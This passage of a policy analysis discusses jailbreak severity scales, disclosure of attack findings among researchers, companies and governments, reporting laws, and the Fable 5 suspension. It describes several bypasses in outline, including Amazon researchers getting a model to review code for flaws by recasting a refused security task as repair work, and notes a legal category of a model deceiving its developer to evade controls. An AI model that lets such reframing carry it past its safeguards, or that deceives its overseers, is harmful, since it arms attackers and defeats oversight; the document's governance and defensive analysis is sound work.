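### A severity scale for jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, the day before it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic described three classes of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers, but only for requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious class.

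The boundary between narrow and universal jailbreaks depends on the definition used. Anthropic's bounty programme defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works regardless of the request, while Timm and colleagues required success on more than 75% of requests in a single domain, so an attack could meet only one of these definitions. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target a high-risk subject. That argument is hard to dismiss for cyberattacks, where one working exploit may be enough.

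Anthropic also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic followed with a fuller draft in early July, which covers only cyber jailbreaks.

| Criterion | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same thing | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
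| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

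The checker adds the four scores, and the total sets a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

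Capability gain depends on how much attack skill the jailbreak provides, and ease of weaponisation on how little prompting skill it requires, so a jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. One that produces expert-level attack code may take an experienced prompter days to get working, while one that anybody can copy from a forum may produce code useful only to a beginner. Capability gain also depends on reliability. If most of the outputs are useless and only an expert can pick out the good ones, the gain is lower because the attacker is supplying the expertise.

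Two invented reports show how the scale works. In the first, someone posts a one-line prompt on a public forum. On the first try, it gets a model to find many kinds of textbook flaws in website code. The prompt would score high on breadth, ease and discoverability, but free scanners find the same flaws, so the prompt's capability gain is zero and it is rated CJS-0.

In the second, a researcher spends three months developing a technique and reports it privately. After many skilled retries, the technique gets the model to find one previously unknown flaw in server software that companies use worldwide, a flaw that only a few top experts could have found. Capability gain scores 4, the maximum. Breadth scores 0 because the technique works on a single vulnerability, and discoverability also scores 0. If ease of weaponisation scores 1, the total is only 5. That looks too low for something so dangerous,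 but Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level. If the technique leaked, discoverability would rise from 0 to the maximum.

In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

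### Comparison with ordinary software flaws

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where scores of 9.0 and above are critical. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, defines four groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, threat metrics cover whether attackers are exploiting it, environmental metrics adjust the score for the organisation using the software, and supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

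CVSS rates a flaw, whereas Anthropic's scale rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, illustrates the difference. According to *Worked Examples*, its CVSS score is 10.0, the maximum. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is only CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. The flaw is still as serious on an unrepaired server, but every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak gives attackers no advantage. Anthropic gives a higher severity rating to a hypothetical jailbreak that could have gotten a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could.

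This moving baseline is the most debatable part of the scale. Once any widely available model can do a task, a jailbreak that unlocks the same task in another model scores lower, even if the task is just as harmful. Each careless model release would therefore make later jailbreaks look less serious. However, blocking a task in one model does little good if an attacker can use another. The baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a falling score doesn't show that the world has become safer.

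CVSS also combines its measurements in a more elaborate way than Anthropic's draft, which adds four numbers. For version 4.0, its designers sorted about 15 million combinations into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the comparisons to rank them from least to most severe. Adding scores makes it easy to see how a rating came about, but it assumes that a point of secrecy offsets a point of danger, and nobody has yet collected expert comparisons to test that.

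Even so, two decades of experience with CVSS suggest that any severity score needs support from other evidence. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to the June proposal from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the four criteria as a starting point. But it points out that organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide which flaws to fix, without checking whether anybody was exploiting them. A separate system now estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each flaw within 30 days, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. An equivalent estimate for jailbreaks would need data on their use in real attacks, and the developers hold most of that data.

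The newsletter's strongest objection is that an attack's severity depends on where the model is running, and Anthropic's draft has no criterion for this. The same jailbreak could make a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing or let an attacker take over an agent that controls a company's servers. A developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the severity rating themselves, as they already can with CVSS's environmental metrics. According to the newsletter, most organisations probably won't do this, because most didn't with CVSS.

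*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a rival scale that deals with part of this gap. Its four criteria are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion largely match Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. Depth is new, and measures whether a jailbreak lasts for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. A technique that stops working after one answer is much less useful to someone who wants an agent to carry out an entire intrusion. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models, so that the severity rating doesn't depend on the developer's own account.

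Resilient Cyber also objects to developers rating jailbreaks of their own models. It would prefer a scale run by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence without removing it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The leading developers set up the Forum, so its proposal could give the industry a shared scale instead of a different one for every company, but it doesn't resolve the objection about independence.

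### Requests that help both attackers and defenders

Many cyber requests are hard to label because defenders do the same things as attackers. A tester hired by a company to break into its network needs the same exploits as a criminal. The only difference may be whether the network's owner gave permission, which a judge reading the conversation usually can't verify.

Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories by how much they favour attackers. Ransomware and other malware are prohibited. Writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it are high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known defenders only. Scanning public systems is low-risk dual use, and Anthropic allows some of it but blocks a large share as part of the safety margin. Repairing known flaws is benign. The categories make labelling more consistent,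 but some of the distinctions are subtle. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited.

A request to find a software flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, and high-risk if they couldn't. A checker therefore has to give the same task to other models rather than just read the answer, and the label may be out of date a few months later. Anthropic ran this test on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. The results gave the argument about that jailbreak a factual basis it had lacked.

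Labellers can handle these cases by judging the output as though they didn't know who asked for it, and recording any evidence of permission or intent separately. If a professional tester jailbreaks the model, the attack still counts as a success, because a criminal could use it too. The separate record keeps the developer from treating the tester as a criminal.

### When experts disagree

Two qualified people can apply the same rule to the same answer and reach different conclusions. Simple agreement figures tend to hide this when failures are rare. Suppose two experts each read 1,000 outputs and each mark 50 as harmful, but only 30 of those are the same outputs. They agree on 960 of the 1,000, or 96%. But because both mark almost everything harmless, they would agree about 90.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes that chance agreement:

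kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so agreement between these experts is well short of perfect. Their disagreement has a large effect on the success rate, which is 3% counting only outputs that both experts marked and 7% counting those that either marked.

A third expert can settle each dispute, as in *Adversarial NLI*, but the tester can also use the disputes to find gaps in the rule. If the experts keep disagreeing about partial instructions, for instance, the rule probably doesn't specify how much detail makes an answer harmful. The tester can then fix the rule and relabel the affected outputs. If the experts still disagree, publishing the range of 3% to 7% is more honest than choosing one figure.

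Disagreements over severity are easier to resolve when reviewers publish the separate scores rather than only a single level such as CJS-2. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the string of codes that shows how they derived it. If jailbreak reports did the same, readers could see, for example, that two reviewers agreed about breadth and differed only on capability gain. They could then run the task on weaker models to find out who was right.

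### The strain on people who read harmful material

Every method of checking a judge depends on people reading the outputs it labels, some of which are distressing. Screening the outputs with a model leaves people less to read, but a larger share of what they read is harmful. In the earlier example, about 2% of all 1,000 outputs are harmful, compared with about 40% of the 50 flagged ones. Mixing in harmless outputs makes the work less grim and shows whether readers have begun to mark everything as harmful out of habit.

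Developers can also limit the hours people spend on this work, rotate them between subjects and let them decline material they don't want to read. But few people are qualified to judge an answer about weapons, and some of these answers are too dangerous to show to many readers. If one of those few experts needs a break, the developer may have no one to give a second opinion on the outputs where a wrong label would matter most.

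## Sharing attack findings among researchers, companies and governments

A confirmed attack on one developer's model often matters to others, because another company's model may have the same weakness and a government may need to judge the danger. But each extra person who learns how the attack works could misuse or leak it. The table shows how a finding is shared, starting with the person who discovered it.

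| Step | Benefit | Risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder tells the developer | The developer can repair its safeguards | The finder may lose their account or face legal action | The finder |
| The developer tells other developers | They can look for the same weakness before attackers do | A leak, or a rival using the finding to win customers | The developer, unless the finder contacts the others directly |
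| Someone tells a government | Officials can test the repair and compare companies | Officials may overreact or fail to keep the finding secret | Whoever holds the finding, unless a law requires a report |
| Someone publishes | Outsiders can check claims and build defences | Attackers can copy the method | Usually the finder, within any terms agreed with the developer |

### From the finder to the developer

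Software security has an established routine for reporting flaws to companies, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately and waits to publish while it prepares a fix. After an agreed period, often about 90 days, the finder may publish. The delay gives users time to install the fix, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring the problem.

Delaying publication until a flaw is repaired makes sense if the repair removes the flaw. But retraining a classifier in response to a jailbreak usually only makes the technique less likely to work. If an update stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who can retry freely still needs only about 20 attempts on average, so publishing the technique after the update would still help attackers. Waiting another 90 days wouldn't change that, and there may never be a safe date to publish.

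The routine also works best when one organisation can repair the flaw for everyone. Log4Shell affected a huge number of companies, but they all used the same software, so its maintainers could issue one repair. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company has to build its own defence, and the finder has to deal with five sets of rules. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

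Many companies don't accept reports of attacks on their AI products. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and another 8% offered little more than a contact address. The other 36% had no public channel. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws specifically. Three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injections accepted reports of those. These counts are too small to give a precise rate for the industry, but they show that someone who finds a jailbreak can't assume the company will accept a report of it.

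The reasons given in Google's policy are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI says that such problems often can't be fixed directly, and Meta excludes results that nobody can consistently reproduce. Google's first reason makes sense for a security team whose job is to protect users from one another. It is a weaker reason to ignore a jailbreak report, because someone who gets weapons instructions in their own session can hurt people who have never used the product.

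A jailbreak that is out of scope for one programme may be in scope for another. Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and Anthropic runs its bounty for universal jailbreaks separately from its ordinary security programme. The finder has to work out which channel applies, possibly for each company whose model is affected.

Government testers can report their findings to companies more easily. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises findings that two government bodies reported to OpenAI. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and worked about half the time. OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

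The UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. The institute worked in repeated rounds and had access that the public doesn't, including to versions of the models without the usual refusals. Independent researchers normally have neither that access nor a standing contact at the company.

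Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the institute want more outsiders to have a formal way to report safeguard bypasses. They said bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful in the same way that vulnerability disclosure is for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that they also suggested principles for running such programmes, based partly on the institute's experience judging a Gray Swan contest.

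### Protection for people who test in good faith

Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so testing may breach them even if the tester finds nothing, or reports a flaw at once and never publishes it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

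Losing an account can end a research project, but prosecution, though less likely, would be much worse. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

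Longpre and colleagues (2025) make a fuller proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use standard reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects, so someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models wouldn't have to negotiate with each company separately.

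Attackers could pretend to be researchers, but a well-written safe harbour wouldn't help them much. It can require prompt reporting, which most attackers won't do, and it doesn't oblige a developer to answer any request that its classifiers would otherwise block. It does give a user who is caught an excuse, and developers already struggle to infer what users intend.

Deciding how far a tester may go is harder. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, researchers should do only the minimum needed to show that a flaw exists. This is sensible for a flaw that exposes customers' data, since a few records are enough to prove it. Proving a universal jailbreak takes more evidence, because the tester has to show that it works across many dangerous requests. That means collecting the material that the safeguards are supposed to withhold.

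Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the company policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't. This is consistent with Stanford HAI's finding, because a clause that protects people who report stolen data may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks.

HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does. The promise covers only authorised research, so a company can narrow it by deciding what to authorise. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work.

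Anthropic's policy also asks researchers not to tell a third party or the public about a flaw without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. Read literally, however, the rule allows the first developer a researcher contacts to delay warnings to other developers whose models have the same weakness. A safe harbour for jailbreak research would need to allow those warnings.

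In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in AI Frontiers that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation behind Timm and colleagues' benchmark, so he stands to gain from better protection, but he has more experience of reporting jailbreaks than most people.

### From one developer to another

Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed a severity scale in November. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies in the pilot as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about attackers and about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, as well as evidence that a model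 has a dangerous capability.

Because these companies compete, the agreement restricts what a recipient may do with a finding. A company may use a rival's jailbreak to improve its own safeguards, build an evaluation or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not for purposes unrelated to safety and security, which presumably include marketing. The Forum also had to design the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors can tell each other.

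There is little public evidence about how well this works. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed companies' reporting practices in November and said it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for cyber and biological risks. In May, the Forum said sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

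Those statements establish that members use the channel. The Forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks members exchanged, how long they waited before sharing them or how many worked on another company's model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share their most serious findings or mostly the ones they lose little by sharing.

The pilot also left out some companies that could benefit most. xAI wasn't among the six, although its Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than any other model in Timm and colleagues' main comparison. The Chinese developers of leading open-weight models weren't included either. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, starting with a voluntary pilot.

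Each new recipient of a jailbreak makes a leak more likely. If every company had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% with six companies and 45% with thirty. Nobody knows the real figure, but the growing risk is one reason a sender might give a larger group only a description of the weakness. The recipients would then have to recreate the attack before they could test for it, and a small company may not have anyone who can.

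### Voluntary reports to governments

Governments discover some attacks themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary, as its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains, and is meant both to inform governments and to help the companies fix weaknesses. Officials mostly depend on someone telling them about attacks that others discover.

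On 30 June 2026, Anthropic promised to share attack findings with the US government. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the appropriate officials. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently, and will give officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.

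Independent testing of the fix is the most useful part of this promise. Without it, officials who learn of a jailbreak have only the developer's word that the fix works. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and "quickly" sets no deadline. The promise would be easier to check if Anthropic committed to reporting, within a fixed number of days, every jailbreak above a certain level on its own severity scale.

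Reporting an attack finding to a government is also risky for a company. After officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Other developers may have concluded that they should report findings before officials hear about them from someone else, or that they should say as little as possible.

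Anthropic also promised to join the clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to form the clearinghouse with other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities, confirms those found and helps distribute patches.

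The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a researcher jailbreaks a model and gets it to find a flaw in hospital software, the clearinghouse can arrange for the software's maker to fix that flaw. But it has no stated role in fixing the jailbreak, which someone could use again to find other flaws. Anthropic's separate promise to notify officials would cover the jailbreak only if the model were Anthropic's.

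The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle in July and said that it had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. At launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A list of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for hackers, so companies have good reason to want to know how the data will be protected before contributing. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

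### What the law requires

Voluntary exchange differs from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority that a defined event has happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks and checking whether safety measures work. A serious jailbreak would be relevant to all of these uses before it hurt anyone, but the main laws generally require a report only after harm.

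The EU's AI Act places a reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice adds detailed deadlines for the companies that sign it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

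| Law | What a company must report | To whom | How fast | Does a jailbreak count if nobody is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay under the Act; first report within 2 to 15 days under the code | Generally no |
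| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally no |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Generally no |

In the EU, a developer might have to report harm that its model caused only indirectly, for example if a criminal disabled a power station with help from a jailbroken model that had only answered questions. The code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment or for certain violations of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the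 company learns that its model was involved.

A jailbreak that has caused no harm may still create a duty under the code. Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The discovery of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could meet that test, depending on how much the explanation relied on the broken safeguard. The company first judges whether the test is met, so this duty is much looser than one with a fixed deadline.

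California's definition covers four kinds of incident. Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This kind doesn't require harm, but it doesn't cover what a user gets the model to produce.

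Under these definitions, serious findings can go unreported. The biological jailbreak that took the UK institute's experts more than seven hours wouldn't have to be reported in California, because nobody was hurt. The rocket project in Yemen probably wouldn't either, although the group got as far as a test launch.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to covering such cases. It included critical failures of technical controls if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a severe jailbreak could arguably have qualified before anyone used it. Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act's definitions close to California's.

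The Frontier Model Forum argues that most near misses should stay out of mandatory reporting systems. It says broad definitions would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones, and companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The first argument is right about jailbreaks in general. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena alone produced thousands of successful attacks, and an official would learn very little from a separate report on each.

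But the Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, and its argument doesn't rule out a narrow duty to report. A law could require a report only when a developer confirms a universal jailbreak for a few listed dangers, such as biological weapons. This would probably produce few reports, since participants in Anthropic's later bounties found only five universal jailbreaks. The law would also cover companies outside the Forum, which a voluntary agreement can't do.

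### How the Arena's organisers divided their attacks

The public learns little from reports filed under the law. California, for instance, exempts them from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries. People outside companies and governments therefore depend on what those who find attacks choose to publish. The Arena's organisers had to decide what to publish about thousands of working attacks at once.

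*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, which the researchers built by selecting up to nine of the 8,648 successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The paper also explains what they shared and with whom.

| Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|
| Each partner developer | All the attack data on its own models and on the open-weight models |
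| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the data from the contest |
| The public | The testing software, and 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but on no closed model |
| Anyone who asks | The option of having a model evaluated on the full benchmark |

This division let each partner start repairing its models without giving its competitors a list of its weaknesses. The two government institutes could look for patterns across companies. The public received attacks that posed little danger to people using closed models, along with software for testing new attacks on any model.

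The arrangement works less well for weaknesses that several companies' models share. The organisers took the 44 benchmark attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. These attacks were some of the most valuable in the contest, but only Anthropic and the two institutes received them in the release. OpenAI would have had them only if participants had also tried them on its models, or if somebody passed them on later. The Forum's agreement allows Anthropic to pass them on but doesn't require it to.

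The American partners received the attacks on the open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, but the paper names no Chinese developer as a partner. Unless the models' developers had a separate arrangement with the organisers, they got only the 95 public attacks, all on Qwen, even though they are best placed to retrain the models.

Outside researchers lost the most. The 95 attacks are about 3.5% of the benchmark, and the organisers chose them because they don't work on closed models. Nearly all of them should fail on every closed model from the contest, so they can't show which of those models is safer. They also can't show whether a new defence on one of those models works, since they would fail with or without it. They are still useful for work on Qwen and perhaps on other open-weight models.

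A researcher can ask for a run on the full benchmark but gets only a score. Without the attacks, outsiders can't check how many are variations on one idea, study why they work, or find out whether the judge was right to accept them. They have to rely on Gray Swan, which also sells red-teaming, or on what the two governments choose to publish.

The organisers could ease this problem without posting every attack online. Gray Swan could offer researchers the full set under nondisclosure agreements like those for its private contests, as long as they remained free to publish their conclusions. It could also publish old attacks once they stop working. It would have to test them first, because attacks on a withdrawn model can still work on other models. When the organisers reran the benchmark on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that wasn't in the contest, 16% of the attacks worked.

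## Acting on a reported attack

After confirming an attack, a developer has to choose among responses that differ in how long they take, how many legitimate users they affect and how much evidence they require.

### The range of responses

The times in this table are rough, and a developer can combine several responses.

| Response | Time needed | Who bears the cost | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|---|---|
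| Block the pattern | Minutes to hours | People whose harmless requests happen to match | One confirmed example, and a search of recent traffic for harmless matches |
| Ban accounts | Hours, once investigators have linked them | Researchers and customers banned by mistake | Signs of intent across many conversations |
| Tighten a safeguard classifier | A day to a few weeks | Anyone who asks about the same subject | Varied examples of the attack, and harmless requests that resemble it |
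| Restrict access | Days | Users who lose access or have to prove who they are | Signs that the model is dangerous in some hands and that classifiers can't tell those users apart |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or more | The developer, and users if the model gets worse at other tasks | Proof that the weakness is in the model and survives many changes of wording |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every user | Reason to expect serious harm that no smaller step would prevent in time and that other models don't already make possible |

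The first two responses are quick but narrow. An attacker can get around a blocked pattern by changing a few words, and banning one person doesn't stop others from using the same technique. Withdrawing a model is also quick, but its downsides are far greater than those of any other response in the table.

In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It made these commitments after losing control of the decision about Fable 5.

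### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

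However, the institute had made progress towards one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a post by Davies, who leads the institute's red team. Within a few hours, his team had a jailbreak that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes also got the model to take several malicious steps as an agent.

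Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a different bypass. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

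Amazon called administration officials about the report on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

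At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

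Officials justified the order partly by the danger and partly by Anthropic's reaction. Administration officials say in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to patch or withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

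Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the rules didn't require them to.

Anthropic disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic also tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Many less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

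The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier.

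DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to detect and address security risks proactively. But Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials, so other developers can't tell what evidence would have prevented the suspension or ended it sooner.

### How serious the Amazon finding was

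If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the finding shows no capability gain and belongs at CJS-0, the lowest level on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Many security professionals agree with this reasoning, and Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 of them signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris doesn't consider the finding a bypass at all, because defenders need models to repair code.

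Administration officials would rate it higher. One told Axios that other models aren't national security threats because they don't surpass the bar set by Mythos. By that reasoning, the danger depends on what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, so even a bypass that has produced only harmless results is a warning. Anthropic's scale instead measures what a particular bypass gives an attacker.

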